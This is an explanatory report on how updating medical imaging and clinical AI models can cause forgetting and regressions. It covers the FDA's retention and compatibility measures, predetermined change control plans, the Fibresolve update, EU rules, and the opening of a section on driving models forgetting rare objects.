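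The experiments measured gains on new tasks, using data from 488 patients. When predicting how soon cancer would return, the extended model put 72.1% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, compared with 66.1% for an existing method. Much of this came from the text of health records, which alone gave 68.6%, while the scans alone gave 62.6%, less than the existing method. The overlap between the model's tumour outlines and those of experts rose from 0.609 to 0.628 on a scale from 0 to 1. It reached 0.657 when Qazi and colleagues added PET scans, but the baseline had used only CT, so part of that gain may come from the extra information.

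Freezing the model also preserves its weaknesses. If a hospital's new scanner made chest diagnosis less accurate, the developer would need to train an add-on for that scanner, and the software would need to identify which scanner produced each image.

### Losses across patient groups

An update could harm some patients more than others while average accuracy stays the same. Ceccon and colleagues compared groups of patients by the share of diseased patients in each that the models correctly identified. The table shows the differences between groups in percentage points, averaged over diseases, for two public collections of chest X-rays. A positive number means the models did better for men than for women, or for patients under 20 than for those over 60.

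| Training | CheXpert: sex gap | CheXpert: age gap | ChestX-ray14: sex gap | ChestX-ray14: age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.8 | 14.8 | −1.0 | −2.4 |
| Distillation (matching the previous model) | 2.8 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Previous model labels old diseases | 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Distillation and replay | −0.2 | 2.3 | −2.1 | −0.2 |

Learning in steps changed the gaps, but not in a consistent direction. On CheXpert, distillation widened the gap between men and women and narrowed the gap between young and old. On ChestX-ray14, it reversed the age gap. A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because a gap can close when a model gets worse for the group it used to perform best on, and every step-by-step method had a lower AUC than joint training.

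These figures compare training methods, not the same product before and after an update. Ceccon and colleagues also excluded plain fine-tuning and replay from their analysis of patient groups, because models trained in those ways had forgotten too much for differences between groups to be meaningful. The study therefore can't show whether forgetting usually does the most harm to patients for whom a model already performs poorly.

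Evidence from outside medicine suggests that a model can become less fair between demographic groups even when it forgets little overall. *Time to Fake It* (2026) examined fake-image detectors that learned to recognise the output of eleven image generators in turn. Fairness didn't decline in step with overall forgetting. On two test sets, it fell substantially although overall forgetting was only 4% and 13%. The proposed explanation is that the detectors forgot features specific to certain groups.

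### How far the benchmarks are from clinical use

Few of these experiments resemble updating a real product. Researchers put existing image collections in a chosen order and signalled to the training program when each new stage began. In a hospital, scanners, staff and patients can change gradually and at the same time. Adding diseases to pre-trained foundation models also remains largely unexplored in medical imaging, according to *Bi-CRCL* (2026), and most earlier studies used other kinds of model.

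The tasks are also much simpler than a diagnosis. A pathologist examines a whole slide along with the patient's history, while the models in the bowel study sorted squares of tissue 224 pixels wide. Wu and colleagues say their methods still need testing on other organs, hospitals, stains and whole slides, and that pathologists should review the errors. None of the experiments measured whether forgetting changed a doctor's decision or harmed a patient.

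Researchers could measure forgetting in these experiments because they still had test images from every earlier stage. Generated scans can replace old training data but are a poor substitute for old test data. If the generator leaves out a rare disease, testing on its scans won't reveal that the model fails to recognise that disease. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have proposed a measure of what an updated model retains, but developers can apply any such measure only to the kinds of patient whose scans they still have. Developers could ask permission to keep a small, fixed test set from each hospital, which would involve far fewer patients than keeping all the training data.

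## How US regulators' researchers measure what an updated diagnostic model has kept

A fixed test set lets a developer compare old and new versions of a model, but it becomes less reliable over time. A developer who checks many candidate updates against the same scans will eventually pick one that happens to do well on those scans, and the hospital's patients may change in the meantime. Developers therefore refresh their test sets. A higher score can then mean that the model has improved or only that the new test is easier.

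Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, proposed three measures to tell these apart. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the paper gives their own views, not FDA policy. The paper covers models that a developer updates in distinct versions while the task, such as detecting a disease on chest X-rays, stays the same.

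### Learning and potential

The method adds one step to ordinary testing: the developer also runs the previous version on the new test set. Two subtractions follow.

learning = new version's score on the new test − old version's score on the new test

potential = old version's score on the old test − old version's score on the new test

Learning compares two versions of the model on the same patients, so the difficulty of the test cancels out. Potential compares the old version's results on two tests, to measure how much harder the new patients are for it. It is called potential because it refers to the performance that an update could recover.

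| | Old version, old test | Old version, new test | New version, new test | Learning | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test, no better model | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Equally hard test, better model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Harder test, better model | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The top two rows follow an illustration by Burgon and colleagues. In both, the reported score rises from 0.60 to 0.80, but only one of the models has improved. In the bottom row, the model has improved but its reported score is unchanged. The change in the reported score always equals learning minus potential.

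Measured learning is only trustworthy if the developer didn't also use the new test set to choose the update. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examined the common rule of accepting any update that scores higher on validation data, when the same data had helped to select it. Across five collections of data sets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on data kept apart from the start. On 12 clinical tasks the figure was 20%. Among updates that seemed to gain half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that seemed to gain more than two points.

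Sunaryono's remedy is to split the data into three parts, choose an update using two of them and test it on the third, then rotate the parts. The update is accepted only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. This cut false improvements to at most 1.7% of accepted updates. The models were conventional, mainly built from decision trees, so the percentages may not apply to fine-tuned foundation models.

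### Retention

Neither learning nor potential involves running the new version on old patients. Retention does. It is a weighted average of the new version's scores on all the earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones. After update number *V*,

retention = Σ *w*(*v*) × *S*(*V*, *v*), with the sum running from *v* = 0 to *V* − 1

where *S*(*V*, *v*) is the score of version *V* on test set *v*. Before scaling, each weight is e^(−λ(*V* − 1 − *v*)). The constant λ sets how fast old data fade, and Burgon and colleagues use 0.5.

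Suppose a model has had two updates. The newer of the two past test sets gets a weight of e⁰ = 1, and the older gets e^(−0.5) = 0.61. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.61, gives 0.62 and 0.38. If the current version scores 0.85 on the newer set and 0.70 on the older, retention is 0.62 × 0.85 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 0.79.

The weights here add up to 1 over all past test sets. The paper's printed formula starts that total at test set 1, leaving out test set 0, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would give a retention of 1.27 in this example, which is impossible for an average of scores that can't exceed 1.

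### The chest X-ray simulation

Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on ResNet-18, a small image classifier pre-trained on ordinary photographs. They trained it to separate chest X-rays of patients with and without a disease, then updated it four times. Each step used 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing. Half of each group had the disease, so changes in its prevalence could not affect the scores. They defined patient populations by the image repository and the type of X-ray equipment, and changed the mix from step to step. They repeated each experiment 25 times and scored the models by AUC.

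| Scenario | Score on the current test | Learning and potential | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual shift from one population to another | Fairly stable | Learning closely followed potential | Fairly stable |
| Same shift, with all but the last layer frozen after initial training | Fell gradually | Learning stayed below potential at every update | Fairly stable |
| Two faster shifts across three populations | Rose unevenly | Both jumped when a new population arrived | Rose at the third update, while the current score dipped |

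In the frozen-layer scenario, Burgon and colleagues attribute the falling score to learning that never reached potential. This only restates the fall, because the reported score must, by arithmetic, fall whenever learning is smaller than potential. The stable retention is the useful evidence, because it suggests that the model was struggling to learn the new population and had not forgotten the old one, as freezing most of the network should cause it to do.

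With the faster shifts, the model's best score came at the second update, when potential was lowest. The test had become easier for the model, so much of that score did not reflect improvement. At the third update a new population arrived, the current score dipped and retention rose. Burgon and colleagues suggest that training on harder images also helped the model with earlier ones. Retention may also have risen because the easy test set from the second update entered the retention average for the first time, with about half of the total weight. That could have raised retention even if the model had not improved on any older test.

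Forgetting was also less likely in the simulation than in many real updates, because each step's data included some of the previous step's patients, which works like replay. The shifts came from remixing existing images, and results from a small network are limited evidence of how a foundation model would behave.

### What retention can miss

Retention measures how well a model performs after its updates, without comparing that to how well it performed before. In the worked example, retention is 0.79 whether the updates lowered the model's score on the oldest test set from 0.90 to 0.70 or left it at 0.70. Backward transfer avoids this problem because it measures the change.

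Retention can rise even while a model forgets. After the first update there is only one past test set, so if the model scores 0.75 on it, retention is 0.75. After the second update, the score on that set drops to 0.70, but retention rises to 0.79 because the average now includes a higher score on a newer set. The three measures were meant to overcome the problem of a changing set of tests, but it still affects retention.

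The fading weights make losses on old test sets hard to see. With λ at 0.5, the oldest test set has 6% of the weight after five updates and 0.4% after ten. If the model's score on that set then fell from 0.90 to 0.60, retention would fall by less than 0.02 after five updates and by about 0.001 after ten. Giving old data less weight makes sense if it came from an obsolete scanner, and Burgon and colleagues say that low retention matters mainly when the old data still represent some of the intended patients. But a rare disease is still dangerous even if the developer collected its scans years ago. A developer can set λ to zero, which weights every past test equally, or choose other weights to suit the product.

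Retention, like overall accuracy, can stay high even when a model can no longer recognize a rare finding, and it can be measured only if the developer has kept the old test sets. Where those exist, the simplest safeguard is to publish every version's score on every set, with separate scores for important groups of patients. Burgon and colleagues provide free software, VIGILANT, that calculates their three measures.

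### Counting the answers an update breaks

Retention, like any total score, can stay the same while an update breaks some answers and fixes others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a compatibility score that accounts for the broken answers. It is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which equals 1 minus Sheng and Lu's regression rate. If both versions are right on 85 of 100 old scans, but the new one gets 10 wrong that the old one got right, the score is 75/85, or about 0.88. *MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on updating language models, lists several related scores, including one that accounts for the new model's overall error rate.

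Ordinary retraining can produce low compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict which patients would die in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The AUC of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 0.40. The AUC of a small neural network rose from 0.71 to 0.84, and compatibility was 0.76.

If the old model had been right about 70% of patients, a compatibility of 0.40 would cap the new model's accuracy at 58%, even though the new model ranked patients better. The 0.40 may therefore depend largely on the threshold, the level of risk at which the software switches its answer from "will survive" to "will die".

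Many hospital tools have no single threshold. They rank patients by risk, and staff decide how far down the list to go. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, designed a score for such tools. It uses pairs of patients, one who had the outcome (such as dying in hospital) and one who did not. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the first patient the higher risk. Then

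rank-based compatibility = pairs both versions rank correctly / pairs the old version ranks correctly

Their example has 11 patients who form 30 such pairs. The old version ranks 26 pairs correctly and the new one 28. The new version corrects three pairs but gets one wrong that the old version had right, so rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96. With thresholds, the old version classifies nine patients correctly and the new version still classifies eight of those correctly, so compatibility is 8/9, or 0.89.

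The AUC is the share of all pairs that a model ranks correctly, so the two versions' AUCs limit how low this compatibility can go:

lowest possible value = (old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC

In the example the new version gets only two pairs wrong. Even if the old version had ranked both correctly, compatibility would be 24/26, or 0.92. The fewer pairs a new model gets wrong, the fewer regressions it can have, but an improved AUC alone doesn't show how many there are.

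Ötles and colleagues then trained models to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using the records of 8,577 patients. They produced 150 ordinary updates of each original model and chose among them based on both AUC and compatibility. The chosen updates averaged 0.947 on rank-based compatibility. Training with a penalty for breaking correct rankings raised this to 0.966, cutting the share of broken pairs from 5.3% to 3.4%. The AUC fell by 0.009, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger penalties often did lower the AUC.

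The penalty has to protect only the old model's correct answers. Bansal and colleagues got worse results when they trained the new model to imitate all of the old model's predictions, including the wrong ones. Similarly, in the experiments on safety training, matching the original model preserved its faults.

Compatibility scores treat every correct answer that an update turns wrong as equally harmful, and developers need to know the right answers to calculate the scores. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that doctors have no universally agreed definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or test for it, so a developer may be unable to tell which version of the model was right.

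### When clinicians have learned to trust the old version

Regressions do extra harm when the people using a model have stopped checking the cases it used to get right. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays every day for four years. One said, "We've learned what it often gets wrong and check those again." That habit is sensible, but it is based on the errors of one version of the model.

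Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes on those patients.

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and she catches them because she checks every younger patient herself. The new version makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, and she catches none. The software now makes 30 fewer errors, but the number that affect her decisions has risen from 0 to 20. She also spends time checking younger patients who no longer need it. The compatibility score is still high, at 0.98, because the new version is right on 930 of the 950 patients the old version got right, but the score doesn't reflect which patients the new errors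 affect.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea by having paid online workers play a game in which they had to spot defective objects, with advice from an AI assistant that was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Always accepting the advice would have earned nothing on average, so players could profit only by learning when the assistant failed, for example on blue squares.

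Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. The teams did better when the update only removed errors, leaving the assistant to fail just on small blue squares. Until they learned the new pattern of errors, teams whose update introduced new kinds of error did worse than teams whose assistant had not been updated.

The game used artificial errors that followed simple rules, and the players were not experts. They also learned after every round whether they had been right. A radiologist may wait months for a biopsy or follow-up scan, or never hear the outcome, so relearning could take much longer in a hospital.

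Users may not notice that a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify faces in old photographs with one of two face-recognition models. The model could change between rounds without notice, and participants correctly judged whether it had changed only 49% of the time. On its own, the newer model found 76% of the true matches, compared with 54% for the older one. The people using it improved far less, picking out 63% of the matches shown to them, compared with 56% with the older model. The task was not medical, but the result shows that much of a model's improvement may not reach the final decision.

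A notice that the software has changed is therefore necessary, but a general one may not help much. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to see why a new version answers the same case differently. The usual explanation tools, such as a coloured map of the areas that influenced a diagnosis, describe only the current version. Hatherley discusses "update cards" that would list changes in a model's performance, training data and likely errors, but warns that they could be too general for a decision about one patient and would add to doctors' workload. A short list of the findings on which the new version is worse would help the doctor in the example more, but the developer can write one only after comparing the versions case by case.

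Testing the model alone can't show how doctors will respond to an update. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with AI results that the researchers had made wrong for 12 of the cases. A developer could adapt this design to test an update by letting radiologists work with the old version until they knew its weaknesses, switching them to the new one, and counting the errors they missed before and after.

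## The US plan for approving changes to medical AI in advance

The FDA normally authorises one version of a medical device. The rules are written for devices that then stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Under either route, a significant change usually requires another application.

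This helps explain why most medical AI is locked, meaning that it does not change with use. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, states that the algorithms the agency had authorised by then were typically locked. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on overseeing medical AI after its release, reports that they generally still are. Forgetting can still affect a locked product, because its maker can retrain a copy of the model and release it as the next locked version.

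In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical devices. The section allows a maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, listing changes it may want to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

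The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for an AI device. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. Plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). The guidance is only advice, but a maker must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the maker departs from the plan, the agency can seek to seize the product or obtain an injunction.

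### What goes into a plan

The description of modifications lists each change the maker intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and making each change specific enough to test. The maker should also state whether people or software will implement each change, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often updates will come. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from more makes of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves.

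In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will carry out and test each change. The protocol covers four subjects:

- Data: where new cases will come from, how experts will establish the correct answers, and how the maker will keep test cases out of training.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a shift in the data.
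- Evaluation: the study design, measures, statistical tests and pass marks for each change.
- Updating: how the maker will install the new version, inform users and monitor performance afterwards.

The FDA wants to know how newer test data will complement or replace older data, so that results reflect current patients. But the maker still needs the old test cases to detect forgetting and calculate retention.

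The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The maker compares the unmodified device with a version that has each change, then considers how the changes might affect one another and what their combined effect would be. The maker writes the assessment before the updated models exist, so it can only predict this effect, which can be hard to do. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned chat models on three tasks in turn, the damage to safety training depended heavily on the order of the tasks.

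### What a plan allows: the patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the device's sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

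If the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin, the maker can update the labelling, inform users and release the new version without another application.

In a second scenario, retraining enables the model to predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this new ability but needs a new application to do so, because the plan included neither the claim nor a method for testing it.

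Other examples in the guidance draw the line in similar places.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different standard for correct answers |
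| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The last row is the most relevant to forgetting. In laboratory experiments, imaging models tend to forget more when they learn new diseases than when they learn images from new hospitals or scanners. In this example, the FDA would review the new disease separately, and the plan would cover the new machines. But new image sources can also cause severe forgetting, as in the white blood cell experiments, so the plan's tests still have to detect it.

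### Which earlier version an update has to match

In the section on evaluation, the FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the last modified version. For the impact assessment, it calls only for a comparison with the device before any changes.

The maker should also commit in the plan to recording any failure it can't resolve and not releasing that change. It may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. For problems that appear only after release, an appendix includes a question about whether the maker has criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version.

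The guidance does not mention forgetting by name. The closest passage recommends checking that a device still meets specifications that an update might affect unintentionally. The appendix adds questions about high-risk patient groups, difficult cases, and whether a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, comes with an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity (the share of healthy patients the device correctly clears).

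A maker who answered all these questions well would detect many kinds of forgetting. But the FDA lets makers set the permitted loss in each plan, and it doesn't ask them to count the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The closest it comes is asking makers who plan to rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model whether they will tell users about clinically important changes in a patient's result.

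### How small losses add up

Suppose a device has a sensitivity of 90%, and each update passes if it is at most 2 points worse than its predecessor. After ten updates, sensitivity can have fallen to 70% even though every version passed. In general, if the first version scores *S* and the permitted loss is *m*, the lowest possible score after *n* updates depends on the comparison:

- Comparing each update with its predecessor allows a score as low as *S* − *n* × *m*.
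- Comparing each update with the original allows a score no lower than *S* − *m*, which is 88% in this example.

Comparing only with the original creates a different problem. If several updates raised sensitivity to 96%, the next one could cut it to 88% and still pass. Patients would lose the 6-point improvement that doctors had come to rely on, and sensitivity would be 2 points below the original. Under the FDA's double comparison, with the same 2-point limit for both, the next version would need at least 94%. A series of small losses could still reduce sensitivity to 88%, but no lower.

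The fall to 70% is a worst case. A maker can only estimate sensitivity from a sample of patients, so a proper test, called a non-inferiority test, requires strong evidence that the true loss is smaller than the limit. With the usual 5% error rate, a version that is exactly 2 points worse would pass only about one time in 20, so ten such passes in a row would be extremely unlikely. Versions with smaller losses pass more often, especially when the test set is large. Ten losses of 1 point each would still bring sensitivity down to 80%.

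Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass. If a maker proposes ten updates that are each exactly 2 points worse than the original, each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly worse treatment can pass its trial and become the standard for testing the next one. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the reference drug's original trials against placebo. Comparing an updated AI device with its original version provides a similar fixed reference.

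Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem in simulations of repeated software updates. They compared simple approval rules with two policies designed to control errors over the whole series of updates. One policy limits the expected number of bad approvals. The other limits the proportion of bad approvals and of bad versions that later serve as benchmarks. Bio-creep occurred frequently under the simple rules. Feng and colleagues concluded that it is a major concern when designing an approval policy.

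When a maker seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, section 515C requires it to use that device's version from before the plan's changes. This stops a series of unreviewed updates from lowering the standard for the next device. But if the FDA later clears an updated version through a new application, that version can become the benchmark. The standard can therefore still fall over the years, though only after the FDA has reviewed the device again.

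A fixed reference also guards only against declines that the maker measures. To keep the patient monitor from missing more and more cases of one rare kind of instability, the maker would need a separate limit for that kind and enough cases of it to test.

### A real update: Fibresolve

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under an authorised plan. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes the software.

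The second version adds a network that uses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The software combines the new network's output with that of the original network. If the extra information is missing, the software uses the original version alone.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients they had used to validate the first. In all, 83 had the disease.

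| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points on each measure, and the second version passed easily. The intervals for the change in performance include zero, so the test gives good evidence against a large loss but doesn't establish an improvement.

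Regressions can also be counted from the published figures. The first version was right about 222 patients and the second about 228, and the two gave different answers for 10. Since each answer is either yes or no, the update must have corrected eight wrong answers and made two correct ones wrong. The second version therefore kept 220 of the 222 correct answers, or 99.1%. The design probably helped, because the original network still contributes to every answer and was the only network used for 29 patients without a lung-capacity measurement.

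A 10-point limit would be generous for a less cautious update. Sensitivity could fall from 41% to just above 31%, which would mean missing about a quarter of the cases the first version detected. A test on 83 patients with the disease would not reliably detect a much smaller loss, so a stricter limit would require more patients.

Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise, but the scans came from registries and trials that collected data between 2005 and 2018, so the results may not reflect current patients or scanners. The test would also become less reliable if IMVARIA reused these 300 patients to choose among many later versions. The update did not improve detection of early disease. Among patients whose lung capacity was above 75% of the expected value, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases.

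Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that this kind of comparison is far more efficient than a new clinical study for each revision. They say improvements could previously take years to reach an authorised product, and that a plan lets patients benefit much sooner.

### How often makers use and disclose plans

Few makers have used these plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, had a plan. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

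The total number of authorised AI devices is much larger. The Congressional Research Service put it at about 1,450 in June 2026, while *AEGIS* puts it at more than 1,500 for the same month. Many of these devices predate section 515C. FDA staff explained in the FDA webinar that a maker who wants to add a plan to an existing device will probably have to file a new application. This may discourage some makers. Dabek and colleagues suggest that low use of the plans may be a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, but they did not identify why so few makers use them.

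Public information about the plans is also incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in the public record of each plan:

| Element | Share of plans that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Among the plans that explained how the maker would notify users, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions. Only 33% included a notice in the software, and 30% included direct messages. Labelling alone is a poor way to warn users of new weak points, because a radiologist who has learned the old version's weak points may not reread the instructions after every update.

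*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with plans, using data up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025 alone, so use is growing. The researchers scored each device's public summary from 0 to 8 for completeness, and the average was 5. None described continuous performance monitoring or how much the data would have to change to trigger retraining. The plans themselves may contain these details, because makers can leave trade secrets out of public documents. But hospitals can't assess safeguards that aren't made public. The researchers want the FDA to require standard public reporting before it authorises a plan.

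Makers and doctors who favour plans are more concerned about delay. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep useful improvements from patients. The trade association AdvaMed defends the wider system in its *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025), noting that the FDA continues to oversee devices after they go on sale and that makers must report adverse events.

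Adverse event reports are unlikely to reveal forgetting, however. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline in performance doesn't count as a reportable event. A doctor who sees one missed diagnosis also can't tell that the previous version would have caught it. The FDA has recognised that it needs better information about performance in use, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure that performance.

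### Generative AI and foundation models

These plans have so far had little to do with the large language models that most studies of forgetting examine. The FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had taken one step in that direction in March, when it gave a RecovryAI application that communicates with patients "breakthrough" status, which is not permission to sell a product.

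The FDA authorises a plan only together with a device, so it had apparently not authorised a plan for a generative device either. The published evidence does not show whether any plan covers a foundation model that does not generate text or images, such as one that analyses CT scans.

The rules would allow a plan for a generative device. In the FDA webinar, an official said that the guidance applies to generative AI but contains no specific recommendations for it. Makers would have to work out the tests with the agency. This could be difficult because the FDA wants a short list of specific, testable changes, while fine-tuning a foundation model can affect abilities that nobody has listed.

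Replacing the underlying model would be even harder to fit into a plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan does not permit unrestricted model replacement or autonomous learning. A maker whose product relies on another company's foundation model might therefore need a new application when that company releases a new version, unless the plan had specified the change and how to test it.

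### The European Union's rule

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exception for changes determined in advance. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets legal requirements, whenever its provider substantially modifies it. This requirement doesn't apply to changes the provider defined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be.

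The exception will matter little for medical AI for some time. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postpones the AI Act's high-risk requirements to August 2028 (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide where some of the Act's requirements can be limited because existing device law already provides equal protection.

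Until then, the main constraint on updates is the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Retraining a model may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, which for most AI devices is done by an independent organisation called a notified body. Because this is expensive, many makers sell models that don't change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the regulation, but the proposal was still in the legislative process in August 2026.

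| | United States | EU AI Act | EU device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a maker get changes accepted in advance? | Yes, with an authorised plan | Yes, if it defined them at the first assessment | Proposed in December 2025 |
| Who reviews the device? | The FDA | Usually a notified body | Usually a notified body |
| When does the rule apply? | Since December 2022 | From August 2028 for high-risk medical AI | Not yet adopted |

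Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but doubt that it will give makers much freedom. A plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative products often can't foresee them. They add that in the United States, a plan's flexibility has depended on what the regulator will accept. They object mainly that plans don't suit models that learn continuously from new data. The risk of forgetting is a reason to keep that restriction, because a model that changes with every new batch of patients would need the comparison with its earlier versions after each change.

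## Driving models that stop mentioning rare objects

Driving software sometimes encounters things that are rare or absent in its driving data, such as an overturned truck, a cow on the road or a police officer directing traffic. No driving data set can cover them all. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, might help because their pre-training covers far more than traffic. A model that learned what a cow is from ordinary photographs might recognise one on a road even if its driving data contain no cows.

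*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, gives this as a main reason to preserve a driving model's general knowledge. Preserving it also matters commercially, because carmakers are moving the driving system and the dashboard assistant onto a single computer, and a model that has lost its general abilities can't do both jobs.

General models need further training before they can plan a path well, so developers fine-tune them on driving images, questions and recorded routes. If this training erases what a model had learned about rare objects, developers lose the benefit they wanted from starting with a general model.

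### How Fidelity Driving Bench finds rare scenes

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, built a test for this kind of loss, called Fidelity Driving Bench. They merged 14 driving data sets that came with language annotations and added a Waymo collection, which they annotated with a Qwen vision-language model. This gave them about 200,000 scenes. Another language model listed the elements mentioned in each scene's annotations, such as "police officer" or "geese". Each element *e* then received a rarity score:

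*r*(*e*) = log( (*N* + α) / (*n*ₑ + α) )

Here *N* is the number of images, *n*ₑ is the number that contain the element, and α is a constant that keeps extremely rare elements from dominating. With 200,000 images, natural logarithms and a negligible α, an element found in half the images scores 0.7, and one found in 20 images scores 9.2.

An image's score is the sum of its elements' scores, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the number of objects grows. Without this factor, a crowded street with 14 common elements could outrank an otherwise empty road with one very rare animal.

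Mao and colleagues took the top 1.25% of images, about 2,500. A Qwen model wrote a new description of each image and listed its noteworthy objects. People then corrected the lists and kept the 1,000 most challenging and unusual scenes for the test.

The models had to describe each scene and name its noteworthy objects. They also answered traffic questions from two other test sets. To score the named objects, a language model compared each answer with the checked list. An object earned 1 if the answer showed that the model had clearly perceived it, 0.5 if vaguely, and 0 if not at all. The average is the model's object recall. The knowledge retention rate is then

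retention rate = recall after fine-tuning / recall before fine-tuning

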